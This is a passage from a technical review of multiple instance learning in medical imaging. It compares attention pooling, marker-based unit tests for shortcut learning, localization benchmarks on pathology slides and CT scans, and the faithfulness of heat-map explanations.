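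where N is the set of all n patches. In words, add the patches one at a time in every possible order and average the change in the score when patch k arrives. Exact calculation is usually impossible for large bags because the number of sets doubles with every patch. If additive scores were Shapley values, they would provide the same result at almost no cost.

Jang and Kwon object that the proof treats a feature multiplied by its attention weight as if it depended only on its own patch, although the weight also depends on the other patches.

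A small calculation shows when the objection applies. If a tumor patch has h = 4, a healthy patch has h = 0, each has a weight of 0.5, and p(z) = z, then the additive scores are 2 and 0. If the network recomputes the weights whenever a patch is missing, the remaining patch gets a weight of 1.

| Order of arrival | Change from the tumor patch | Change from the healthy patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor patch first | +4 | −2 |
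| Healthy patch first | +2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +3 | −1 |

The Shapley values are 3 and −1, which are not proportional to 2 and 0. The healthy patch has a negative value because including it reduces the tumor patch's weight. If the weights stay at 0.5 when a patch is missing, the tumor patch always adds 2 and the healthy patch always adds 0, so the additive scores equal the Shapley values.

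Javed and colleagues are therefore right when the weights are frozen, and Jang and Kwon are right when the network runs again on the remaining patches. The second case applies when someone asks whether the verdict would have been different without a piece of tissue.

The objection does not affect the more modest claim that the scores in additive pooling add up exactly to the verdict. For that reason, a later paper, *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, still counts additive pooling among only two inherently interpretable designs for slides. Another option is to estimate Shapley values directly, as *Shapley Values-enabled Progressive Pseudo Bag Augmentation for Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2023) does, using attention to speed up the calculation.

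### New designs that constrain attention

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 are intended to make the weights more trustworthy during training. Du and colleagues address a problem with learning features and attention at the same time. They trained an attention network on bags of photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 kinds of object. Its accuracy on single photographs fell to the level of random guessing, even though its feature extractor had already been trained on other images.

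Du and colleagues argue that training shifts the attention layer toward the features of parts whose predicted class currently agrees with the bag's label. If those features keep changing, what the layer learned in one round no longer applies in the next. They therefore compute attention from each part's predicted class probabilities instead of its features. They also create several altered versions of each photograph, multiply the predictions for these versions to choose one class, and train the network to give every version that class. Training existing networks toward a common class raised accuracy by more than 19 percent on bags of CIFAR photographs. But because the chosen class comes from the network's own predictions, this step would reinforce any consistent mistake about an object.

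*LadderMIL* also lets the network produce its own patch labels. It gives the 5 percent of patches with the highest attention the slide's label and trains the attention network to classify them. When performance on slides stops improving, it gradually raises the share to as much as 20 percent. The paper uses Jang and Kwon's requirement to argue that the network can now learn to label patches, since each label depends on the patch's own features. The labels can still be wrong. If 50 of a slide's 10,000 patches contain tumor, the top 5 percent is 500 patches, and at least 450 of them are healthy tissue labeled "tumor".

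Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, change what the network combines. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active components, to find visual concepts that people can recognize. They then build the slide classifier on these concepts and let people intervene in it. In principle, a person could recognize that a concept is ink and remove it, which training on slide labels can't do.

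CAR-MIL, by Chraki and colleagues, trains two sets of attention weights at once. The ordinary set produces the verdict. The second, counterfactual set has to stay close to the first and yet weaken the case for the correct answer. Both sets use the same features and the same classifier. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

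where α and λ set the importance of the last two terms. The first term penalizes wrong verdicts. The second is small if switching from the ordinary to the counterfactual weights lowers the score of the correct class more than the scores of the others. The third measures the distance between the two sets of raw attention scores, either as an average absolute difference or by the angle between them. An earlier method, CIA-MIL, compared the learned weights with random ones, whereas CAR-MIL learns which change of weights would matter.

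Chraki and colleagues tested it on two tasks with handwritten digits. In "four bags", the label depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In "adjacent pairs", a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking quality on a scale up to 100. The last column averages the results for digits that support the label and digits that contradict it.

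| Task | Source of the scores | Supporting digits | Supporting and contradicting digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bags | Ordinary attention weights | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Four bags | Same network, each digit as its own bag | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Four bags | CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Adjacent pairs | Ordinary attention weights | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Adjacent pairs | Same network, each digit as its own bag | 78.5 | 78.5 |
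| Adjacent pairs | CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 |

On the four-bags task, CAR-MIL is no better than ordinary attention at finding the supporting digits. It has a large advantage in the last column because ordinary attention does not score contradicting evidence. Chraki and colleagues used low weights as a substitute for that score, but a low weight may just mean that a digit is irrelevant. Giving the ordinary network one digit at a time works nearly as well as CAR-MIL and requires no new training. Counterfactual training has a clearer advantage on the adjacent-pairs task, where a digit's meaning depends on the others.

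On lymph-node slides the results were mixed, with patch scores of 94.8 or 91.7 depending on the distance measure, compared with 93.2 for ordinary attention. Adding the method to TransMIL raised its patch score only from 28.2 to 32.6. The gain may have been small because TransMIL's patches have already exchanged information, and new weights can't undo that. Counterfactual training wouldn't reject a decoy either. If ink appears only on tumor slides, moving weight away from the ink lowers the tumor score, and the training objective rewards that drop.

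## Tests for models that rely on what is missing

Suppose a laboratory stamps every slide it has cleared of cancer. A network trained on the laboratory's slides could learn to answer "tumor" whenever it finds no stamp. Its verdicts would be right as long as the laboratory kept stamping cleared slides. But a heat map of a tumor slide would highlight some patch even though no patch was the reason for the verdict.

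Such a rule violates the standard assumption that only a positive part can make a bag positive. Under this assumption, adding or removing a negative part never changes the true label. A model that mistakes ink for tumor is wrong, but it still follows the assumption because it reacts to something that is present.

Whether a network can learn from an absence depends on its pooling. Suppose it gives a tumor patch a score of +3, healthy tissue 0 and a stamp −10. If the verdict depends on the highest score, adding a stamp to a slide with tumor leaves its score at 3. If it depends on the average, a slide with one patch of each kind scores (3 + 0 − 10) / 3, or about −2.3, because the stamp outweighs the tumor. Weighted averages have the same weakness, so conjunctive pooling, which did best at labeling single digits, does not prevent this.

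### The marker test

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial data to find out which models learn from absences. They call such data sets algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software. Each part is a list of 16 random numbers. In background parts the numbers vary around 0. Evidence comes in two forms, one with numbers around 1 and one with numbers around 0 that vary more widely. A harmless marker has numbers very close to −10. The test then runs as follows:

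1. Every negative training bag gets background parts and one marker.
2. Every positive training bag gets background parts and one to four pieces of evidence, but no marker.
3. The model trains on the bag labels.
4. In the test bags the marker changes sides. Positive bags now contain evidence and a marker, and negative bags contain only background.

Two simple rules fit the training labels: "contains evidence" and "contains no marker". The marker is far easier to detect than the evidence. The average of the 16 numbers in a part is about 0 (give or take 0.25) for background, about 1 for the shifted evidence, and −10 for the marker. A model that learned to detect the evidence does as well on the test bags as in training, but one that learned to rely on the marker's absence gets every test verdict wrong. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test.

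Raff and Holt trained each network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000.

| Model | Basis of the verdict | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Highest score of any part | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Highest score of any part | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Combined features of all parts | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | Weighted average of features | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | Pooling after parts exchange information | 1.000 | 0.000 |
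| Graph network | Pooling after linked parts exchange information | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | Attention based on an associative memory | 0.495 | 0.488 |

(The names mi-Net and MI-Net differ only in their capitals, but the networks work differently.)

These four networks had an AUC of 0.000, meaning they scored every negative test bag higher than every positive one, so they had thoroughly learned the wrong rule. Their training scores were slightly better than those of the two networks that learned to use the evidence. Testing on new bags from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the error either.

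Raff and Holt trace the failures to the last layers of these networks, which can use the combined features in any way that fits the labels. They also list the Hopfield network among the failures, but by their own rule it did not fail, because it never learned the training data, even when they varied its size and number of layers.

*Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CausalMIL, which assumes that two groups of hidden factors produce each part. In a tissue patch, the shape of the cells would belong to the group that determines the label, and the color of the stain to the group that the patch inherits from its slide. The model compresses each part into a few numbers that estimate these factors and predicts the part's label from the first group only. Bags help separate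 the two groups because patches from one slide share a stain, while cancer cells from several slides show what stays the same when the stain changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, apart from their order and scale, if the bags differ enough and several other conditions hold.

This machinery probably isn't why CausalMIL passed the marker test, since mi-Net passed without it. Both networks take the highest part score, which is enough to keep a marker from lowering a verdict.

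### Tests with two kinds of evidence

Some verdicts require several kinds of part, each present at least a set number of times. Researchers call this the threshold assumption, and the standard assumption is its simplest case. Raff and Holt wrote two tests for it, which we call the pair test and the counting test. In both, a bag is positive only if it contains parts of both kind A and kind B.

The pair test uses the marker again. A negative training bag contains the marker and one part of either kind A or kind B. A positive training bag contains one to four parts of each kind and no marker. In the test bags, as before, the marker appears in the positive bags instead of the negative ones.

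The counting test has no marker. Negative training bags contain one or two relevant parts of a single kind, and positive ones contain one or two of each kind. A model could ignore the kinds and answer "positive" whenever a bag has three or more relevant parts. If half the training bags are positive, this rule classifies 87.5 percent of the training bags correctly. In the test, each negative bag contains 35 to 40 relevant parts of a single kind, so a model that counts parts will rank it above every positive bag.

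| Model | Pair test, training AUC | Pair test, test AUC | Counting test, training AUC | Counting test, test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.744 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.752 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.807 | 0.827 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.949 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.997 | 0.678 | 0.995 | 0.000 |
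| Hopfield network | 0.540 | 0.503 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

Attention pooling solved the pair test perfectly, although the same kind of marker had misled it completely in the marker test. A network that can learn from an absence evidently doesn't always do so. Raff and Holt don't explain the difference. They also give a single figure for each model, with no error bars, so it is unclear whether attention pooling would pass again. They still reject attention pooling as a threshold model, because any such model must also handle the standard case.

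mi-Net's drop from 0.999 to 0.000 is puzzling. A network that scores parts separately and takes the highest score can't check for both kinds, but it can reach an AUC of about 0.84 by giving high scores to kind B, because positive bags contain more of those parts and so tend to have a higher maximum. Two older methods that also rely on the highest score, mi-SVM and MI-SVM, reached 0.818 and 0.828. Moving the marker can't make such a model do worse on new bags, because an extra part never lowers a positive bag's highest score and a missing one never raises a negative bag's. Raff and Holt attribute mi-Net's drop to overfitting, but a network that had memorized its training bags should end up near 0.5, not with a perfect reversal. An implementation detail seems a more likely cause.

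Other figures for the pair test also contradict each other. MI-Net's test accuracy was 0.000, which would mean every negative bag scored above the cutoff and every positive bag below it. Its AUC would then also have to be 0, but it is 0.827 in the table. The figures for the marker test have no such contradictions, so they deserve much more weight.

### What a pass and a fail prove

A reversal in the marker test is strong evidence, since no model that takes the highest part score can do well on new bags like those used in training and then reverse its ranking because the marker moved. An AUC just below 0.5 is much weaker evidence. With 10,000 test bags, half of them positive, chance alone typically shifts an AUC by about 0.006, so mi-Net's 0.496 in the counting test is indistinguishable from guessing, although it counts as a failure under the rule.

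Failing a test is a defect only if the test's assumption holds for the task. In Jang and Kwon's digit experiment, one label required a 1 and no 7, so a network had to use the absence of a 7 to predict that label correctly.

Raff and Holt stress that a pass proves less than a failure. Their example is single-instance learning (SIL), which is not designed to respect the standard assumption but still passed the marker test with an AUC of 0.998. SIL gives each part the label of its bag. The marker occurs only in negative training bags and the evidence only in positive ones, so these parts are all labeled correctly. If the highest part score then determines the verdict, as is usual, the marker's low score has no effect. In the counting test, where most of SIL's labels for relevant parts in positive bags were misleading, its AUC was 0.180.

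A model can pass even while relying partly on the marker. For example, it might add 3 points for evidence and subtract 2 for each marker.

| Bag | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive, training | 3 |
| Negative, training | −2 |
| Positive, test (one marker) | 1 |
| Negative, test | 0 |
| Positive, with two markers | −1 |

The test AUC is 1 because positive bags score 1 and negative bags score 0. But a positive bag with a second marker scores lower than a bag of pure background. Adding several markers to the same positive bag and tracking its score would reveal the problem.

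The marker test also covers only one kind of misleading part, so it can't detect a network that has learned to rely on a decoy found only in positive bags, such as ink on tumor slides.

### Green patches on real slides

In *Attention Is Not What You Need*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2024) repeated the marker test with the CAMELYON16 lymph-node slides. They tinted 20 percent of the patches green on each normal slide in the training set, but on each tumor slide in the test set. Every model had a training AUC of 1.000. The table compares the models' results on the tinted test set with those on the ordinary slides.

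| Model | Slide AUC, ordinary | Slide AUC, tinted | Patch F1, ordinary | Patch F1, tinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| IBMIL | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| TransMIL | 0.84 | 0.00 | – | – |
| DSMIL | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| CausalMIL | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| FocusMIL | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

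FocusMIL, Liu and colleagues' own method, scores each patch with a small network and uses the highest score. The tint hardly affected FocusMIL or CausalMIL. The result for DSMIL, which combines a highest-score branch with an attention branch, was very unstable, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.776.

With attention pooling, the slide verdicts reversed almost completely, while the F1 score on patches, already poor, barely changed. Someone who checked only the patch labels would have seen little sign that the network now used the green tint to reach its verdicts.

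Liu and colleagues argue that taking the highest score pushes a network to rely on the shape of tumor cells, because a stain that varies among tumor slides and also occurs on normal ones can't explain the labels. The argument is reasonable for such stains but doesn't cover a perfect decoy. Their experiments also show that obeying the assumption isn't enough. During training, mi-Net often classified slides correctly but mislabeled their patches, and it could fail completely on new slides.

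### Harmless content as a disguise

Relying on absences is most dangerous when somebody can exploit it. A program is malicious if one piece of it is malicious, so malware detection fits the standard assumption. An attacker can't delete the malicious piece without giving up the attack, but can add as much harmless content as they like. Spammers added innocent words to their messages to get past early filters, which is known as a "good word" attack. Raff and Holt point out that attacks of this type have also worked on commercial antivirus software.

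Suppose a detector averages the scores of a file's pieces and calls the file malicious if the average is above 0. If the malicious piece scores +3, adding four pieces that score −1 each brings the average to (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2, and the detector misses the file. If the detector uses the highest score instead, the file still scores 3 however much padding it contains. Some malware researchers have built detectors this way, so that a feature can count as a sign of malice but never as a sign of innocence. The attacker then has to disguise the malicious piece itself, which the marker test doesn't measure.

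The same problem can occur in hospitals without an attacker. If a network has learned that unstamped slides contain tumor, it will raise false alarms in any hospital that doesn't use the stamp. Staff would notice those quickly. A tumor slide stamped by mistake is worse, because the network would classify it as healthy and nothing would draw attention to the error.

### How far the results apply to newer models

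The networks that Raff and Holt tested date from 2002 to 2022, and most of those that Liu and colleagues added are about as old. Many later designs keep the same kind of unrestricted final layer, according to *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025), which Raff and Holt co-wrote. But the paper bases this on descriptions of the designs, not on running the tests.

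They did run all three tests on their own 2025 model, VSA-MIL. It passed with AUCs of 0.987 in the marker test, 0.873 in the pair test and 0.915 in the counting test. The model compares every part with several learned reference patterns, finds the best match for each pattern, and bases its verdict on the weakest of these best matches. An additional part can only improve a match, so a marker can't lower the score. (The printed algorithm takes the minimum over the parts instead, which would allow one harmless part to make a positive bag negative. The test results suggest that the software follows the description in the text.)

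Models that respect the assumption may be somewhat less accurate on ordinary test data. Dhrubo and colleagues compared VSA-MIL with published results for DSMIL on six collections of medical images. VSA-MIL had the lower AUC on four of them, including CAMELYON16, where it scored 0.856 against DSMIL's 0.894. On PANDA, a collection of prostate slides, VSA-MIL scored higher, with 0.934 against 0.872. Dhrubo and colleagues suspect that models like DSMIL get part of their scores from signals that the assumption rules out, but these comparisons can't show how large that part is.

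The 2026 designs described earlier, such as CAR-MIL, seem to have no published results on these tests. The data are easy to obtain, because the *torchmil* software library (Castro-Macías, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) includes Raff and Holt's test data along with 14 MIL models. The *torchmil* paper reports only how well those models classify CAMELYON16 slides. TransMIL, which reversed its verdicts in the marker test, has the second-highest accuracy on those slides, at 95.4 percent.

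## How well models locate evidence in data with labeled parts

CAMELYON16 includes outlines of its tumors, so researchers can score a model's evidence as well as its verdicts. Doubts about such evidence date back to at least 2018, when Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling and noted that earlier methods labeled individual parts inaccurately and differed in how they labeled the same parts.

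### Scores for localization

Most benchmarks use a part's attention weight as the model's score for that part and compare it with the experts' label. The AUC of these weights is called the patch AUC, or the slice AUC for scans.

The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter measure than AUC when positive parts are rare. Precision is the share of flagged parts that are positive, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. Lowering the cutoff step by step gives a curve of precision against recall. If 50 of 10,000 patches contain tumor, random weights give an AUC of 0.5 but a precision-recall area of about 0.005.

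Attention correctness is the share of the weight that falls on true evidence:

$$\text{attention correctness} = \sum_{k:\, f(x_k)=1} a_k$$

Suppose a head scan has four slices with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third show bleeding. The AUC is 0.75, the precision-recall area is 0.83 and the attention correctness is 0.6. If the weights become 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the order of the slices stays the same, so the AUC and the precision-recall area don't change. Attention correctness rises to 0.98 because it depends mostly on the few parts with the largest weights, whereas the AUC depends on the order of all the parts.

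### Lymph nodes and breast tissue

In *SGPMIL*, Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025) scored the attention of eight models against expert outlines. They used 129 test slides from CAMELYON16 and the test slides of BRACS, a set of 547 breast-tissue slides labeled benign, atypical or malignant. All eight models used the same patch encoder.

In the paper that introduced SGPMIL, the slide AUC of standard attention pooling on CAMELYON16 was not significantly below SGPMIL's. The table's exact slide scores come from Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025), *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*. They trained the same designs with a different encoder, so the slide and patch columns describe different trained networks. CLAM is a variant of attention pooling that also groups patches into clusters.

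| Model | Slide AUC, CAMELYON16 | Patch AUC, CAMELYON16 | Patch AUC, BRACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.975 | 0.910 | 0.560 |
| CLAM | 0.970 | 0.792 | 0.590 |
| TransMIL | 0.978 | 0.803 | 0.852 |

The slide scores lie within 0.008 of each other, while the patch scores on the same collection differ by up to 0.118.

Lolos and colleagues built their model in steps that allow a cleaner comparison, since the encoder and the slides stay the same. They started from AGP, an older model that estimates a probability distribution for each attention weight instead of a single number. One change made a patch's average attention score depend directly on its features. The other let each weight vary separately between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer had to add up to 1.

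| Version | Slide AUC | Patch AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AGP | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| With direct use of features | 0.976 | 0.821 |
| With separate weights | 0.970 | 0.822 |
| With both | 0.979 | 0.970 |

Each change raises the slide AUC but lowers the patch AUC by about 0.13. A developer with only slide labels would welcome either change and could not detect the drop from the slide scores. Adding separate weights to the version that uses features directly then raises the patch AUC by 0.149 but the slide AUC by only 0.003, which is well within the variation between training runs.

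Lolos and colleagues credit the separate weights, because they let many patches have high weights at once, but this can't be the whole explanation. Separate weights made results worse when they were the only change, and a version whose weights still added up to 1 reached a patch AUC of 0.965 after a simplification that ignored correlations between patches.

Attention pooling's fall from 0.910 on CAMELYON16 to 0.560 on BRACS has at least two plausible causes. BRACS has three diagnoses, and an attention weight doesn't show which one a patch supports. Li and Su also found that the evidence on BRACS slides is redundant, so a network can ignore most of it without a penalty.

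A low AUC is compatible with good choices at the top of the ranking. If a network ranks a share s of the positive patches above everything else and orders the remaining patches at random, then

$$\text{AUC} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

With s = 0.12, the AUC is 0.56. A network with that AUC could therefore flag a correct patch on every slide, or its weights could be almost pure noise. The AUC doesn't distinguish these two cases, but the success rate would, because it depends only on the top-ranked patch.

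TransMIL's score of 0.852 shows that the patch features contain information about the BRACS outlines. TransMIL exchanges information between patches, which may help it spread weight over all similar-looking tissue. In the comparison by Chraki and colleagues, the same design located tumors in lymph nodes poorly, so its rank seems to depend heavily on the data and on how researchers extract its weights.

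Lolos and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely the weights, read as probabilities, match the actual frequency of positive patches. On BRACS, attention pooling had a calibration error of 0.062 and TransMIL 0.188, although TransMIL ranked patches far better. The two measures can disagree because a model that gave every patch the average frequency would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish positive patches from negative ones.

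### Bleeding in head scans

The evidence can be anywhere on a pathology slide, but in a scan of the body, anatomy makes some positions much more likely than others. A model can therefore score well on body scans by learning those positions.

Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, compared pooling methods on nine brain scan tasks. One data set, with 21,744 head CT scans and 752,803 slices, has expert labels for individual slices. Bleeding inside the skull appears in 8,882 of the scans. The networks learned only from labels for whole scans, and their image encoder was pretrained on everyday photographs. All scores are averages over three random splits of the data.

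For comparison, Harvey and colleagues added a rule that does not use the image. It weights each slice by a bell curve centered on the middle of the scan, with a standard deviation of one slice.

| Source of the weights | Scan AUC | Slice AUC | Slice precision-recall area | Attention correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.920 | 0.500 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Attention pooling | 0.919 | 0.736 | 0.634 | 0.547 |
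| TransMIL | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.435 |
| Smoothed attention | 0.925 | 0.831 | 0.713 | 0.509 |
| Bell curve, no image | – | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.701 |

The plain average gives every slice the same weight, so its weights don't show where the bleeding is. Its verdicts are still as good as those of attention pooling and nearly as good as the best. The bleeding extends over a mean of 12 neighboring slices, which is enough to affect the plain average.

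The bell curve scores higher than every learned method on slice AUC and attention correctness, and ties with the best on area under the precision-recall curve. About 99 percent of its weight lies on the five or six middle slices, so a program that always flagged a middle slice of a bleeding scan would be right roughly 70 percent of the time, and someone who saw only that success rate might conclude that the program recognizes blood.

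The two scores also rank the learned methods differently. TransMIL orders the slices better than attention pooling, but it puts less of its weight on slices with bleeding. Neither score shows which method is better for a display that marks one slice.

Harvey and colleagues tentatively suggest that averaging does worse when the evidence is small, as with silent strokes, which are often under a centimeter wide. On 800 MRI scans, averaging had an AUC of 0.610 for these strokes, compared with 0.689 for a network that processes the whole volume at once. But on 10,000 scans, the two scored 0.666 and 0.675, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sites.

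### Attention shaped like a bell curve

Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, turned the embarrassing baseline into a training method. "Normal" refers to the normal distribution, the bell curve, and has nothing to do with healthy patients. During training, the method repeats these steps for each scan:

1. Treat the attention weights as probabilities and compute the mean and variance of the slice position.
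2. Draw a bell curve r with that mean and variance.
3. Add a penalty for the difference between the curve and the weights, Σ rⱼ log(rⱼ/aⱼ), to the usual penalty for wrong verdicts.

The curve's center depends on the scan, so attention can still move away from the middle. The penalty favors one compact group of slices over scattered slices. A version for TransMIL gives each of its eight attention components its own curve, which allows for several separate injuries.

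The test covered the head scans, 7,279 chest scans (some showing a blood clot in the lungs), and 4,711 abdominal scans (some showing an injury). Radiologists had labeled every slice, and the researchers used these labels only for scoring and for estimating the best achievable results. Each table cell lists the scan AUC, then the slice AUC.

| Method | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.920 / 0.500 | 0.669 / 0.500 | 0.625 / 0.500 |
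| Attention pooling | 0.919 / 0.736 | 0.664 / 0.558 | 0.639 / 0.526 |
| The same with the penalty | 0.925 / 0.871 | 0.678 / 0.866 | 0.651 / 0.663 |
| TransMIL | 0.925 / 0.792 | 0.663 / 0.585 | 0.684 / 0.579 |
| The same with eight curves | 0.926 / 0.869 | 0.662 / 0.869 | 0.677 / 0.634 |
| Middle of the scan, no image | – / 0.850 | – / 0.780 | – / 0.573 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.927 / 0.896 | 0.700 / 0.871 | 0.776 / 0.717 |

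On the chest scans, the penalty raised the slice AUC of attention pooling by 0.308 but the scan AUC by only 0.014, so an evaluation using scan labels alone would have barely detected the change.

On the chest scans, the guided networks find the slices with clots almost as well as a model trained on slice labels, but they barely distinguish scans with clots from scans without them. The scan ceiling comes from a classifier that received the average features of exactly the slices experts had marked, along with those of slices from similar positions in healthy scans. Its AUC was only 0.700, which suggests that the features contain little information about clots. The slice AUC of 0.87 probably reflects anatomy, because within a scan that has a clot, a network can score well by selecting slices from the level of the body where clots usually lie.

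The slice AUC covers positive scans only, a limitation that Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes acknowledge, so a network that attends to the same level in every patient would get the same score. Comparing a network's scores for slices at that level in patients with and without clots would show whether it reacts to the clot.

### Evidence in artificial sequences

The same study includes sequences of 20 to 60 parts, generated by the process described earlier for runs of neighboring parts. In a positive sequence, 12 neighboring parts have one of their 768 measurements shifted by half a standard deviation. Everything else is noise, so there is no anatomy to help locate the evidence. The training set has 10,000 sequences.

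| Method | Sequence AUC | Part AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.752 | 0.500 |
| Attention pooling | 0.751 | 0.546 |
| Attention pooling with the penalty | 0.751 | 0.541 |
| TransMIL with eight curves | 0.766 | 0.706 |
| Middle of the sequence | – | 0.689 |
| Best possible | 0.810 | 0.884 |

Attention pooling would have an AUC of about 0.64 if it had learned which measurement matters and scored each part by that measurement. Its actual AUC is only 0.546, although its overall verdicts are close to the best possible. The bell-curve penalty doesn't help attention pooling here, perhaps because the signal from a single part is too weak for the curve to center on.

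Selecting the middle of the sequence scores 0.689 even though the run's position is random, because every possible run of 12 parts in a sequence of 20 includes parts 9 to 12. A benchmark can therefore favor the middle just because the evidence is long relative to the sequence, and the same would happen with a long event in a short video. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes propose applying their method to video, since unusual events usually occupy consecutive frames, but they haven't tested this.

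### A diagnosis based on darkness

While estimating the best possible performance at diagnosing scans, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes found that an irrelevant feature could give nearly perfect diagnoses. They averaged the features of each positive scan over the slices that experts had marked. Healthy scans have no marked slices, so for those they first tried averaging over every slice.

The slices at both ends of a scan are darker than the rest. They went into the averages for healthy scans but rarely into those for diseased ones. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly by darkness alone, agreeing with the radiologists without using any information about bleeding, clots or injuries.

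They removed the shortcut by giving each healthy scan the slice pattern of a randomly chosen diseased scan, stretched to the right length. They suspect a weaker version of the shortcut remains in the abdominal data, where 6.6 percent of the scans cut off part of an organ. A pattern borrowed from one of these scans may land on the wrong part of the body. That would make the estimated ceiling of 0.776 too high.

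In this case the researchers' data preparation created the decoy, and they noticed because the result was too good. The ordinary test score would not have revealed the problem, since the test scans were prepared the same way. In pathology, *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) looks for such dependence with a method called HIPPO, which changes the patches on a slide and runs the model again. HIPPO revealed biases in attention-based models.

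### Different maps from the same model

All of these scores depend on what researchers take as the model's evidence. In the digit experiments by Chraki and colleagues, one trained additive network scored 53.4 for locating supporting and contradicting digits when they used its attention weights as evidence and 76.8 when they used its additive scores, though its verdicts were the same in both cases.

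Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, compared six ways of producing a map from a trained slide model:

- attention weights;
- Single, which gives the model one patch at a time;
- relevance propagation, the method from *xMIL* that passes the output back through the layers;
- integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature as the input grows from a blank reference to its actual value;
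- two simpler measures of sensitivity, the squared gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

The maps were scored by *patch flipping*, which needs no expert labels. The method removes patches step by step, once from the top of the map's ranking and once from the bottom, and runs the model after each step. If the map is faithful, removing the top patches lowers the output quickly and removing the bottom ones doesn't. The score is the area between the two curves.

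Suppose a model adds contributions of +3, +1, 0 and −2 from patches A, B, C and D, so its output is 2. One map accounts for the sign of each contribution, while the other, like an attention map, ranks patches by the size of their contributions regardless of sign.

| Map's ranking | Output, removing from the top | Output, removing from the bottom | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −1, −2, −2 | 4, 4, 3 | 5.3 |
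| A, D, B, C | −1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 |

The second map loses more than half the score because it places D, which counts against the verdict, near the top.

Across ten data sets, two encoders and three types of slide model, attention maps were unfaithful in almost all cases. The methods Single, relevance propagation and integrated gradients consistently did best, though which of the three came first depended on the task and the type of model. These results contradict a 2026 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, which lists highlighting the patches that drive the decision as a strength of attention.

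Single's good result is somewhat surprising, because the method ignores all relations between patches. Hense and colleagues found that neither Single nor attention explained the verdict on the misclassified HPV slide described earlier. In their 2024 tests, relevance propagation had its largest advantage where a transformer predicted a biological marker from the whole slide. Single may work for most slides but fail on those where the combination of patches matters.

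The ranking doesn't hold for every kind of model either. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) studied an image network for prostate cancer. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, was more faithful than relevance propagation. Class activation maps, which use the network's late layers, were better than both. Occlusion took almost 27 minutes per slide.

How researchers remove a region also affects the result. In a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), replacing regions with a fixed intensity made every method look about as good as random masking, probably because the network reacted to the artificial gray patches. Blocking the network's attention to those regions left the image intact and separated the methods much more clearly. Slide models have an advantage because researchers can drop a patch from the bag without replacing it.

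Patch flipping measures whether a map shows what the model relies on, while comparing the map with expert outlines measures whether it highlights the tumor. If a model relies on ink, a faithful map highlights the ink and scores poorly against the outlines. An unfaithful map of the same model might highlight the tumor and score well. Choosing the map that best matches the outlines would then hide the model's reliance on ink.

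Even a faithful ranking doesn't show how many of the top patches the verdict needs. *ReaMIL* (2026) points out that high-attention patches may not be enough for the correct verdict, and that the other patches may be enough without them. It therefore trains an extra component to select a small set of patches that preserves the verdict, with a fixed budget for its size.

### What expert labels leave out

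Some patches don't contain enough information to determine their label. For example, Hense and colleagues note that a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma can look the same within one patch. A pathologist who outlines the tumor sees the surrounding tissue, so a network that scores each patch separately can lose points for a patch that no expert could have labeled without that context.

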